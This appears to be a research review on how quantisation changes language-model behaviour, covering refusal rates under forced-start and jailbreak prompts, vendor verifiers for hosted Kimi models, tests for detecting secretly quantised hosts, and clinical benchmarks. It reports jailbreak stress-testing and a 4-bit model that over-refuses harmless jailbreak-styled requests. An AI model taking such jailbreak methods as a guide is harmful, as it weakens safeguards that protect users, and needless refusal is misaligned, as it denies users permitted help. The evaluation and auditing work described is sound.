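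Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already compared rounding with artificial errors of the same size in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, but they measured general performance rather than refusals. According to Kaya, the two had similar effects in some model families and different effects in others.

### How the study works

Kaya used three chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit copies came from mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers. By default, it rounds weights to evenly spaced values in groups of 64. In each comparison, the original and the copy ran in the same software on the same prompts, and both always output the most likely next token. A change of software, which may have affected Kadadekar's results, therefore cannot explain a difference between the original and the copy here.

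The models faced harmful requests in two settings:

- With a forced start, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 requests and let the model continue. This tests how easily a refusal gives way.
- With a free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts from a public collection and began its own reply.

An AI judge labelled the replies. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which build produced each reply or how the judge had labelled it. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

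### The 8-bit control

Running the same 16-bit weights twice produced identical text. Rounding them to 8 bits barely affected how well the models predicted reference text. But when the start of the reply was forced, only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's stayed the same word for word. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts respectively. Changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so the rate of harmful replies shifted by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and none of these shifts was statistically significant.

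Churn, the share of prompts whose label changed, is therefore poor evidence of damage by itself. It roughly doubled at 4 bits, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. But when Kaya used random sampling with the 16-bit models, two runs of the same weights produced different labels on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that 5–12% of prompts changed label between runs even without random sampling, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

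The amount of churn without quantisation depends on the task and the software. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list. Restarting the server, changing the serving program, changing the batch size or switching a low-level routine altered at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Rounding to 8 bits altered 0.88–2.12%, and rounding to 4 bits 3.50–5.79%. These rates are lower than Kaya's, probably because the models make a single choice, so a small error can't grow as it can over a long reply.

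### Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks

On the 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The numbers of prompts behind these rates are:

| | 4-bit copy complied | 4-bit copy did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The copy stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, so the shift is (13 − 54)/400, or −10.3 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 67 changed prompts. If rounding had no overall direction, the changes would be like 67 tosses of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would have a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in two million.

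Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of this test for any compressed or sped-up model. They warn that treating the two sets of results as independent exaggerates the uncertainty. For Kaya's data, that mistake would widen the margin of error from about ±3.9 points to ±6.7, so a 5-point shift would look like chance.

The same test can also show no clear direction even when many decisions change. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) rounded a small reward model, which scores other models' answers, to 4 bits. Of its 2,985 decisions, 60 became wrong and 59 became right. More decisions changed than in Kaya's Llama test, but the p-value is 1.00.

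Further checks supported Llama's fall in compliance. On the same prompts, the 8-bit copy's compliance did not change significantly (−1.3 points). The 4-bit copy's compliance also fell according to a second judge (−7.2) and on a different set of harmful requests (−5.0). Kaya had first noticed the effect on 200 other prompts, where it was −14.5 points, and used the 400 new ones to confirm it. The retest was worthwhile because Qwen3-4B's 10.0-point rise in compliance on the first set shrank to 3.8 points on the new prompts, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

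The 4-bit Llama refused more harmless requests when they were written in the style of jailbreaks, so it is not simply a safer model. Its refusal rate on 210 such requests rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, with 17 new refusals and 5 requests no longer refused. The rate hardly changed on plainly worded harmless requests. The copy seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in this style without getting better at recognising harm. This comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

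### Qwen2.5-3B continued more harmful replies

With a forced start, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of prompts and the 4-bit copy on 24.2%, according to the judge. This 6.2-point increase is the net result of 68 changes towards harm and 33 away from it. The weighted human labels give a much larger increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4).

Much of the disagreement concerns unfinished replies. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit copy's replies reached that limit. Many opened cautiously and had just begun to comply when they were cut off. The judge usually counted a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly started to provide it.

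The human figure is better evidence of the shift's direction than of its size. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge had given the two builds different labels, but only 50 of the other 461. Kaya found only the copy's reply harmful in 34 of the 101 pairs and only the original's in 9, a difference that accounts for 4.4 points of the shift. The other 15 points come from the 50 sampled pairs. Each sampled pair in which the judge had found neither reply harmful represents about 16 prompts, so changing the label of one reply in such a pair could move the estimate by 2.8 points. Kaya was also the only human labeller.

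Each shift appeared in only one setting. Llama's rate did not change with a forced start, by the judge's count, and Qwen2.5-3B's shift of −2.3 points with a free start was not significant. An audit that used only one setting would have missed one of the two shifts.

A non-significant result does not prove that nothing changed, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend equivalence testing for showing that a difference is negligible. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit.

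Kaya chose a limit of 5 points either way. With a forced start, the intervals for Llama (−3.0 to +3.0) and Qwen3-4B (−3.6 to +0.4) both stayed within that limit by the judge's labels. By the human labels, neither did, because the intervals were too wide (−9.1 to +10.7 and −10.8 to +0.3). A shift of 4 points would be within the limit, but it would mean 22 more harmful replies to the 562 prompts, which some organisations would consider too many.

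### Artificial errors of the same size

To separate the pattern of the rounding error from its size, Kaya made 16-bit models with artificial errors in their weights. Suppose rounding changes a weight from −0.42 to −0.375, an error of +0.045. The artificial versions treat that weight as follows:

- The mirrored version subtracts the error, giving −0.465.
- The scaled versions add half the error or twice the error, giving −0.3975 or −0.33.
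- The shuffled versions give the weight an error that belonged to another weight in its group of 64.
- The Gaussian versions replace the errors with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled so that the total error in each row of weights has the same size as before.

Kaya also added the real error unchanged to check that this construction behaves like the actual 4-bit copy. The table shows the change in compliance from the original, in percentage points, as scored by the judge.

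| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, added in 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

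If any disturbance to its weights made Qwen2.5-3B comply more, the random errors would have done so too, but its six shuffled and Gaussian versions averaged +0.4 points, and Llama's six averaged −1.1. Both estimates changed direction when the signs of the errors were reversed, whereas a general tendency to comply would have produced the same shift, though neither estimate was significant by itself. When the errors were scaled, the shift grew almost in proportion, which makes a chance result less likely.

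Shuffling the rounding errors within each group is a more specific test, because it keeps the exact error values and changes only which weight receives each one. For Qwen2.5-3B, shuffling removed nearly all of the shift. For Llama, the shuffled versions still averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so the placement of the errors may not fully explain it.

The results support the second explanation, that the pattern of the error determines the direction of the shift, but they do not show that rounding is generally worse for refusals than random noise. One Gaussian version moved Llama by 6.5 points and one shuffled version moved it by 7.3, both more than the real error moved Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya's confidence intervals account for variation between prompts but not between random errors, and six random errors is a small sample. Llama's six shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points,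 so the shift from the real error is less than two standard deviations from their average. Rounding error may be just another fixed pattern whose effect nobody can predict without testing it. Each user runs one file with one pattern, so an average shift near zero does not mean the shift in their file will be small.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found something similar for a harmless preference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to prefer pandas. Although the lists never mentioned pandas, the trained models gave "panda" as their favourite animal with a probability of 53–56%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral lists. HQQ, a 4-bit PTQ method, raised the 53–56% figure to 61–67%, while NF4 lowered it to 28–30%, even though their errors differed in size by only about 4%.

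When HQQ's rounding errors were shuffled, the preference, measured as the excess over the neutral models, was between 0.22 and 1.58 times its original strength. With the unshuffled errors it was 1.33 to 1.40 times, well within that range, so here too the real rounding error seems to have an effect similar to that of shuffled errors.

Refusals may be more stable than this preference, because developers teach them explicitly. When Masud and Shefa trained models on text that explicitly praised pandas, the same treatments left the preference at 0.64 to 1.19 times its original strength. However, this training also changed the weights less, and Masud and Shefa could not tell whether the explicit text or the smaller weight change explained the result.

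### Differences between 4-bit formats

Kaya also compared formats and rounding methods on the two models that had shifted:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, mlx-lm | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, mlx-lm default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | excluded (faulty build) | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
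| Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

MXFP4 did the most damage to Qwen2.5-3B's ability to predict text but did not significantly change its forced-start behaviour. It caused Llama's largest fall in compliance among these builds. With MXFP4, Qwen2.5-3B also failed to stop in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts and wrote the user's next message itself.

Q4_K_M did not significantly shift compliance in either model, which fits Kadadekar's finding of only small changes in that format. Its extra bits do not explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, because compliance did shift, by +4.1 points, in another mlx-lm copy with 5.00 bits per weight. Q4_K_M still changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-3B's shift (−4.4 to +2.1 points) lies within the 5-point limit. Llama's runs from −0.8 to +6.0, so a modest rise in compliance remains possible.

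Kaya made the Q4_K_M files without an importance matrix. Builds made with one contain different rounding errors, so someone still has to test them.

A perplexity test would not reliably find the affected builds. With half the real rounding error, Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points, but its loss on reference text rose by only 0.005 per token, which is probably too little for such a test to detect.

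Measurements inside the models were no more reliable. The 4-bit errors moved the activations in the expected direction along the pattern associated with refusing, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Masud and Shefa likewise found that HQQ and NF4 both preserved more than 99% of what training had added to the weights, even though they had opposite effects on the preference.

For small models, testing the behaviour directly is practical. Kaya's logged runs, which cover every build, control and judgement in the study, took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. A team checking one copy would need only a fraction of that time. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit copy showed a significant shift after correction for the number of tests.

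### Larger models and developers' own QAT

All three of Kaya's models are small. Larger models may shift less. Shewale and colleagues found that rounding to NF4 changed 6.83% of decisions in a reward model with 0.6 billion weights but only 1.21% in one with 8 billion. However, they tested models that score answers, and nobody appears to have repeated Kaya's tests on a large chat model.

Every quantised build in the study was made with post-training quantisation (PTQ), so the study did not test any checkpoint that a developer made with quantisation-aware training (QAT). The MXFP4 results in particular do not apply to gpt-oss, because Kaya rounded models that had already learned when to refuse, while OpenAI post-trained and tested gpt-oss with the rounding in place.

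Kaya's artificial errors also do not simulate the effects of the further training in Google's QAT copies of Gemma. A paired comparison could still test those copies by giving the original and the QAT version the same harmful and harmless requests and counting the changes in each direction.

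## Moonshot's tests of companies that host Kimi

Kaya could compare two builds prompt by prompt because both ran on the same computer. Most people who use a very large model never handle its weights. They send their prompts to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and returns the text. Few customers could afford the hardware to do this themselves, since VESSL used 16 data-centre chips to run Kimi K3. The host chooses the checkpoint, the number format and the software. Moonshot has published two sets of tests for checking whether a host's version of Kimi behaves like Moonshot's own.

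### What customers can find out about a hosted model

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 services that sold access to Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Four advertised 16-bit weights, 15 advertised 8-bit and eight advertised 4-bit. The other ten didn't state a number format. Even a host that advertises "4-bit" may not say who made the copy or how.

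Hosts can differ in more than the weights they use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open models in late 2025, lists differences in context length, safety filters and quantisation, and concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify the service. Some differences come from the software's default settings. *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from SGLang to running that model with its popular serving program, recommends storing the attention data for earlier tokens in 8 bits on AMD chips, and warns that this slightly reduces accuracy. A host that follows the guide uses Moonshot's weights unchanged but computes less precisely.

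Customers who buy through a gateway, which passes requests on to other companies, know even less. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways and found cases in which a different model answered without notice, the service lost earlier parts of a conversation, or the bill did not match the advertised price.

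Users can't reliably learn a model's size or quantisation by asking it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put such questions to several open models, and fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

### The tool-call test

Moonshot AI's first set of tests, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, focuses on tool calls, the structured messages that a model outputs to make the surrounding software do something, such as search the web. It sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with recorded ones from Moonshot's official service. Each request contains a conversation and a description of the available tools. Half of the requests are public, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test that anyone can run.

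The test produces two main scores. One is the share of the host's tool calls that have a valid structure, meaning that they fit the description of the tool. A search tool in the test set requires a list of queries, for instance, so a call that supplies a single piece of text instead of a list is invalid. The other score, F1, measures how well the host agrees with the official service on when to call a tool:

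F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls made on requests where the official service also called a tool. Recall is the share of the official service's tool calls made on requests where the host also called one. A host that called a tool on every request would have perfect recall but poor precision.

The table shows most of the results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. SGLang and vLLM are open-source serving programs, not hosts.

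| Service or program | Tool calls | Valid calls | Valid structure | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (official) | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% | baseline |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100% | 73% or more |
| NovitaAI | 1,778 | 1,715 | 96.46% | 72.22% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.52% | 73% or more |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.22% | 73% or more |
| Parasail | 2,108 | 1,837 | 87.14% | 73% or more |
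| DeepInfra | 2,071 | 1,800 | 86.91% | 73% or more |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 1,668 | 85.76% | 73% or more |
| Together | 1,893 | 1,602 | 84.63% | 73% or more |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 3,037 | 83.05% | 68.10% |

A host can do well on one score and badly on the other. NovitaAI had the second-best structure score of any outside host but fell just short of the 73% pass mark for F1, while Together passed on F1 despite a much lower structure score.

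Chutes called a tool almost twice as often as the official service. Judging by its F1 score, it made about 1,910 of the official service's 1,958 calls, plus roughly 1,750 others. Rounding errors alone are unlikely to double the number of calls, so a fault in the prompt format or settings seems more plausible.

### Why the pass mark is only 73%

An F1 of 73% between two copies of the same model is close to what Moonshot AI's official service scored when Moonshot ran it several more times. Those runs averaged only 76% against the recorded responses. The test uses random sampling, at a temperature of 1.0, so the same weights often call a tool on one run and not on the next.

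If a repeat run also made 1,958 calls, an F1 of 76% would mean that the two runs had about 1,488 calls in common. Each run would have called a tool on about 470 requests where the other did not. The runs would therefore differ on whether to call a tool for about 940 of the 4,000 requests, a churn of 23.5% with no change of weights, precision or host. Without the repeat runs, a reader of the table might have concluded that a host with an F1 of 76% was running a damaged model.

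The pass mark is still fairly generous. The lowest official run scored 75.81%, very close to the average, because random differences largely even out over 4,000 requests. A host that scored 74% would pass despite being well below every run of Moonshot's own service. Moonshot's table gives exact figures only for hosts that failed, so readers cannot tell which of the others came close to failing. A host that called a tool on every request would score about 66%, so the range between a useless result and a perfect one is much narrower than the percentages suggest.

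### Failures with Moonshot's own weights

A host can score poorly without having quantised the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer ran the test on an earlier model, Kimi K2-0905, using the weights that Moonshot had published. The engineer's copy made 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 for the official service.

The engineer traced the failures to three faults:

- The prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. Moonshot's chat template adds the marker only if the serving program passes it a certain setting. vLLM withheld that setting as a security precaution, because Moonshot's code did not list it explicitly. The model then often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to the user.
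- vLLM converted empty messages into a list. The template expected text, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- The parser, which picks out tool calls from the model's text, expected identifiers such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser failed and vLLM threw away an otherwise usable call.

Moonshot corrected the template, which fixed the first two faults and made the third less common. With the same weights, valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007 (the report also gives 971, apparently from a different run), and F1 reached 83.57%. These formatting faults did far more damage than any difference between hosts in the November table.

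Even after the corrections, 318 of the 1,325 calls were invalid, often because the model called a tool that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked at the time. As the model writes a call, the Enforcer removes every token that would lead to an unavailable tool. Suppose a request offers only a search tool, but the model gives an image generator a probability of 60% and search 30%. The model would usually write an invalid call, but the Enforcer rules out the image generator and any other unavailable tool, so the model has to choose search.

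A host can therefore score 100% on structure without matching Moonshot's model, because the same technique would work with a badly quantised copy or a different model. The technique also can't make a call sensible, since a search for the wrong thing can still have a valid structure. Moonshot's own 100% is partly due to the Enforcer, and Fireworks' 100% may be due to something similar.

In the November results, Parasail, DeepInfra, Google Vertex and Together all scored within three points of vLLM on structure. They may have been running vLLM, or similar software, without an enforcer. They also had less to gain from secretly quantising K2 Thinking than from quantising an ordinary 16-bit model, because Moonshot released it in INT4. A host could still have converted the weights to another 4-bit format, but the tool-call scores don't show whether any did. Finding out would require running Moonshot's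 original file on the same host's software with the same settings.

### The April 2026 verifier

Moonshot released a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had often reported unexpectedly low benchmark scores since K2 Thinking came out. Many of these cases involved the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot set fixed values for temperature and top-p in its own service's thinking mode. It then found widespread differences between hosts and its official service.

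The new verifier has six checks:

1. A preliminary check that the host enforces the required settings. A host must pass this before going on to the others.
2. OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images.
3. MMMU-Pro, which uses varied images to check that the host prepares them correctly for the model.
4. AIME 2025, the competition mathematics problems, as a test of long answers.
5. The tool-call test, with the same two scores as before.
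6. SWE-bench, in which the model fixes bugs in real software. Moonshot has not released this one, because it depends on a separate environment for running code.

Moonshot chose the mathematics test to expose quantisation damage and faults in the stored attention data that short tests miss. Each answer can be up to 98,304 tokens, which is long enough for small errors to build up.

It also repeats each of the 30 problems 32 times, giving 960 answers. The official service got 98.4% right, with about 15 wrong answers. One extra mistake would lower the score by 3.3 points if each problem were attempted only once. With 960 answers, two runs of an unchanged model should usually differ by no more than about a point, so a host that scored 95% would have a real problem.

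A low AIME score could result from either rounding or a software fault. A copy with a high score might still have damage that harder tasks would reveal, because the AIME problems are easy for K2.6. Moonshot does not give results for a deliberately quantised copy, so the report doesn't show how much damage the test can detect. None of the six checks covers refusals or jailbreaks.

The full set of tests took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours, which a hosting company can afford. A customer who tests a host from outside doesn't need the chips but has to pay for the tokens, and the mathematics test alone could use up to 94 million.

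Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but in the announcement it published scores only for its own service. No scores for companies that host K2.6 appear to be public, so the November 2025 table may still be the most recent comparison of Kimi hosts. In the model card, *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI tells hosts to check their set-up with the verifier. NVIDIA names the verifier as its evaluation method on its page for Kimi K2.5, but the scores there include tests, such as GPQA Diamond, that are not among the verifier's six checks.

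Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the test as a way to choose a provider and also promotes the company's official service. Moonshot wrote the test, set the pass mark and uses its own service as the standard, so a host whose answer differs from Moonshot's loses points even if the answer is equally good. Half of the tool-call test is public, so hosts can repeat that half, which makes it harder for Moonshot to misreport the results. However, hosts can also study the public prompts and adjust their services to do well on them.

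### Statistical tests from outside

Researchers have developed more general tests that need only the host's text and a trusted local copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If both sources run the same model, an answer from the host should resemble a local answer as closely as two local answers resemble each other. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

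MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are local answers, y and y′ are answers from the host, k is the number of matching positions, and E is the average over pairs. If two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but a local answer and a host answer match in 11, the result is 12 + 12 − 22 = 2. To test whether 2 is more than chance would produce, the researchers repeat the calculation many times with local answers in place of the host's.

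With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked. They then tried it on 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output: Fireworks reused stored answers to similar prompts, and Together used quantisation. Yet Together passed every test, so either the services tested were not quantised or the test missed it. (Liang is a co-founder of Together. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.)

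A flagged service has not necessarily been quantised. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. The difference can also be trivial. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the MMD test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

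Zhu and colleagues propose a test that compares how likely answers are instead of their exact text. For each of 100 prompts, they get one answer from the host and 100 from the local model. They score every answer by how high its tokens rank among the local model's predictions, then find where the host's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, the host's positions across the prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

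They tested both methods on hosts that secretly answer some requests with a quantised copy. The table gives the detection rate in per cent, averaged over every share of substituted requests from none to all. The tests have a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so a result near 5 is no better than chance.

| Quantised copy | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6 | 50.0 |
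| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9 | 4.3 |

Simpler methods are worse at detecting quantised copies. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text from four models and text from their 8-bit copies, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Benchmark scores were also too close to help much. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

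Detection is even harder when the test must allow for legitimate differences between hosts, such as the temperature, the default system prompt or penalties for repeated words. Mei and colleagues adjusted the older tests so that these differences would not trigger them. With 200 requests, the adjusted MMD and rank tests failed completely to detect a host that used a different model for 10% of its answers.

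Their own method handles this better. For each answer, it measures how surprising the tokens are to the claimed model, compared with what that model's own text would usually score:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the average surprisal under the model's probabilities at that point, and σ² is the variance. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary services.

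But the test is designed to detect a different model, not a quantised copy of the right one. Mei and colleagues included 8-bit and 4-bit copies among the honest variations that it should accept. On short answers, it flagged the eight services that advertised 4-bit weights in no more than 1.3% of audits. On longer answers, it never flagged the three Qwen services in that group, but it flagged the five Gemma services at rates from 2.3% to 52.5%. Most of those five also ignored the requested temperature, so quantisation may not be why they were flagged. A customer who uses this test can be fairly confident of catching a host that swaps in a cheaper model, but will learn little about the precision of the weights.

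Some hosts also return the probability of each token, which makes quantisation much easier to detect. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check that software alone can provide. It isn't exact, because the probabilities vary slightly between chips and serving programs. Hosts can stop returning the probabilities, which would prevent the check.

The most reliable option they discuss is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which program and weights it has loaded. On a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the text generated per second by less than 3%. But the host has to agree to use it, and the customer needs a checksum to compare with the certificate. If the developer publishes one for the file it evaluated, the customer could check whether the host is running those weights.

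## What an evaluation covers in high-stakes use

A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers may have to use a quantised model. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, measured a peak of 146.3 GB of memory for Qwen2.5-72B in bf16, which takes two large data-centre chips. In NF4, a 4-bit format, the model needed 43.0 GB, little enough for one. The published test results may not apply to the smaller copy, and in medicine a mistake can injure someone. (Users of gpt-oss have less to worry about here, because OpenAI measured its HealthBench scores in the 4-bit format it released.)

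### Clinical tests of quantised models

*Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on eight sets of biomedical texts and questions. The tasks included finding the names of diseases, identifying interactions between drugs and answering exam questions. On average, 4-bit rounding lowered scores by no more than 1.5 points on any type of task, and 8-bit rounding by no more than 5.4.

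These averages include some much larger losses. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.2% in 16 bits and 55.5% in 8 bits. Its 4-bit copy scored 70.5%, so the number of bits cannot explain the drop. Two medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and Med42-70B, sometimes produced repetitive nonsense in 8 bits.

The 8-bit software is the likely cause. Lazem and Teahan found that LLM.int8(), apparently the same method, produced unusable output from Med42-70B and Llama 3 70B because it converts activations to a 16-bit format that does not suit these models. When they rounded the same weights to 8 bits by a simpler method, both models worked. Kaya's 8-bit copies, made with other software, showed no significant shift in refusals, but a hospital can't assume every 8-bit copy is safe.

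Zhan and colleagues could not use 11.3% of the full-precision models' outputs, 13.9% of the 8-bit copies' and 12.0% of the 4-bit copies', often because the answer was missing or in the wrong format. A hospital's software can detect these failures and ask again, but it can't detect a wrong diagnosis in the right format. The study's preprint, *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025), described the losses as negligible, whereas the published version advises testing each combination of model, task and software.

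*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, along with copies made with GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits. At 4 bits, the score of BioMistral, a model trained on medical papers, fell by a fifth on a set of Indian medical entrance questions, from 21.3% to 17.1%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was probably failing to answer in the expected form, so the drop is weak evidence of lost medical knowledge.

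*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic task, emergency triage, in which the model assigns each patient one of five urgency levels. The table gives some of the more informative results from the three studies.

| Study | Model and precision of the copy | Test | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit | MedQA | 73.2% | 55.5% |
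| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B, 4-bit | MedQA | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | MedQA | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | HealthBench (150 conversations) | 49.4% | 38.0% |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Med42 8B, 4-bit | MedQA | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | Refusals of harmful medical requests | 37.3% | 30.7% |
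| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, 4-bit | Emergency triage | 68.9% | 43.1% |

After quantisation, Llama 3.1 8B kept its exam score but lost 11 points on HealthBench, where it had to write its own answers. That loss may be real, but each model graded its own answers, so quantisation could also have changed the grading. Qwen2.5 7B did nearly as well on exams as before but refused about 138 of 450 harmful medical requests, down from about 168. This fits Kadadekar's finding that quality scores do not reliably indicate whether a copy still refuses harmful requests.

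Twagirayezu and Mitra also made 4-bit copies using MedQA training questions as the calibration text, instead of Wikipedia articles. Llama's MedQA score then fell to 26.9%, close to guessing. Med42 8B's MedQA score fell from 56.9% to 26.6%, while its score on the Indian questions rose from 26.0% to 56.1%. Such large, opposite changes probably reflect how the copies picked or formatted their answers more than their medical knowledge. All of these files would still be labelled "GPTQ 4-bit", even though the hospital would get very different results depending on which one it used.

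The triage scores fit a test of 209 cases, which would mean 144 right answers at 16 bits and 90 at 4 bits. The mistakes also became more serious. Weighted kappa, which penalises answers more the further they are from the correct level, fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Lee and colleagues do not explain how they made the 4-bit version, so a better conversion might lose much less. They also do not report whether the 4-bit version underestimated urgency more often, which is the more dangerous mistake.

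Evidence on extracting data from medical records is mixed. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* found that three 4-bit models on a laptop did substantially worse on pathology reports than the 16-bit models tested first. But *For clinical data extraction, QLoRA attains accuracy close to LoRA* reports that fine-tuning a quantised model worked nearly as well as fine-tuning at full precision.

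### Disagreements on individual decisions

Lazem and Teahan compared individual decisions instead of scores. In each of their test's 2,500 decisions, which are based on the case reports of 2,484 patients, a model accepts or rejects a finding that another model extracted. They ran 11 models with 7 to 72 billion weights in bf16 and in several quantised forms, and set a limit of 5% on how often a quantised copy could disagree with its original. The copy decided only the cases in which it was confident enough to stay within the limit, and the original decided the rest.

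With simple 8-bit rounding, every copy could decide at least 99.8% of the cases. These rounded weights were stored in 16-bit form, so this tests the rounding but saves no memory. With equally simple 4-bit rounding, the share ranged from 0% to 94%, depending on the model. NF4, another 4-bit format, did much better, at 82% to 100%.

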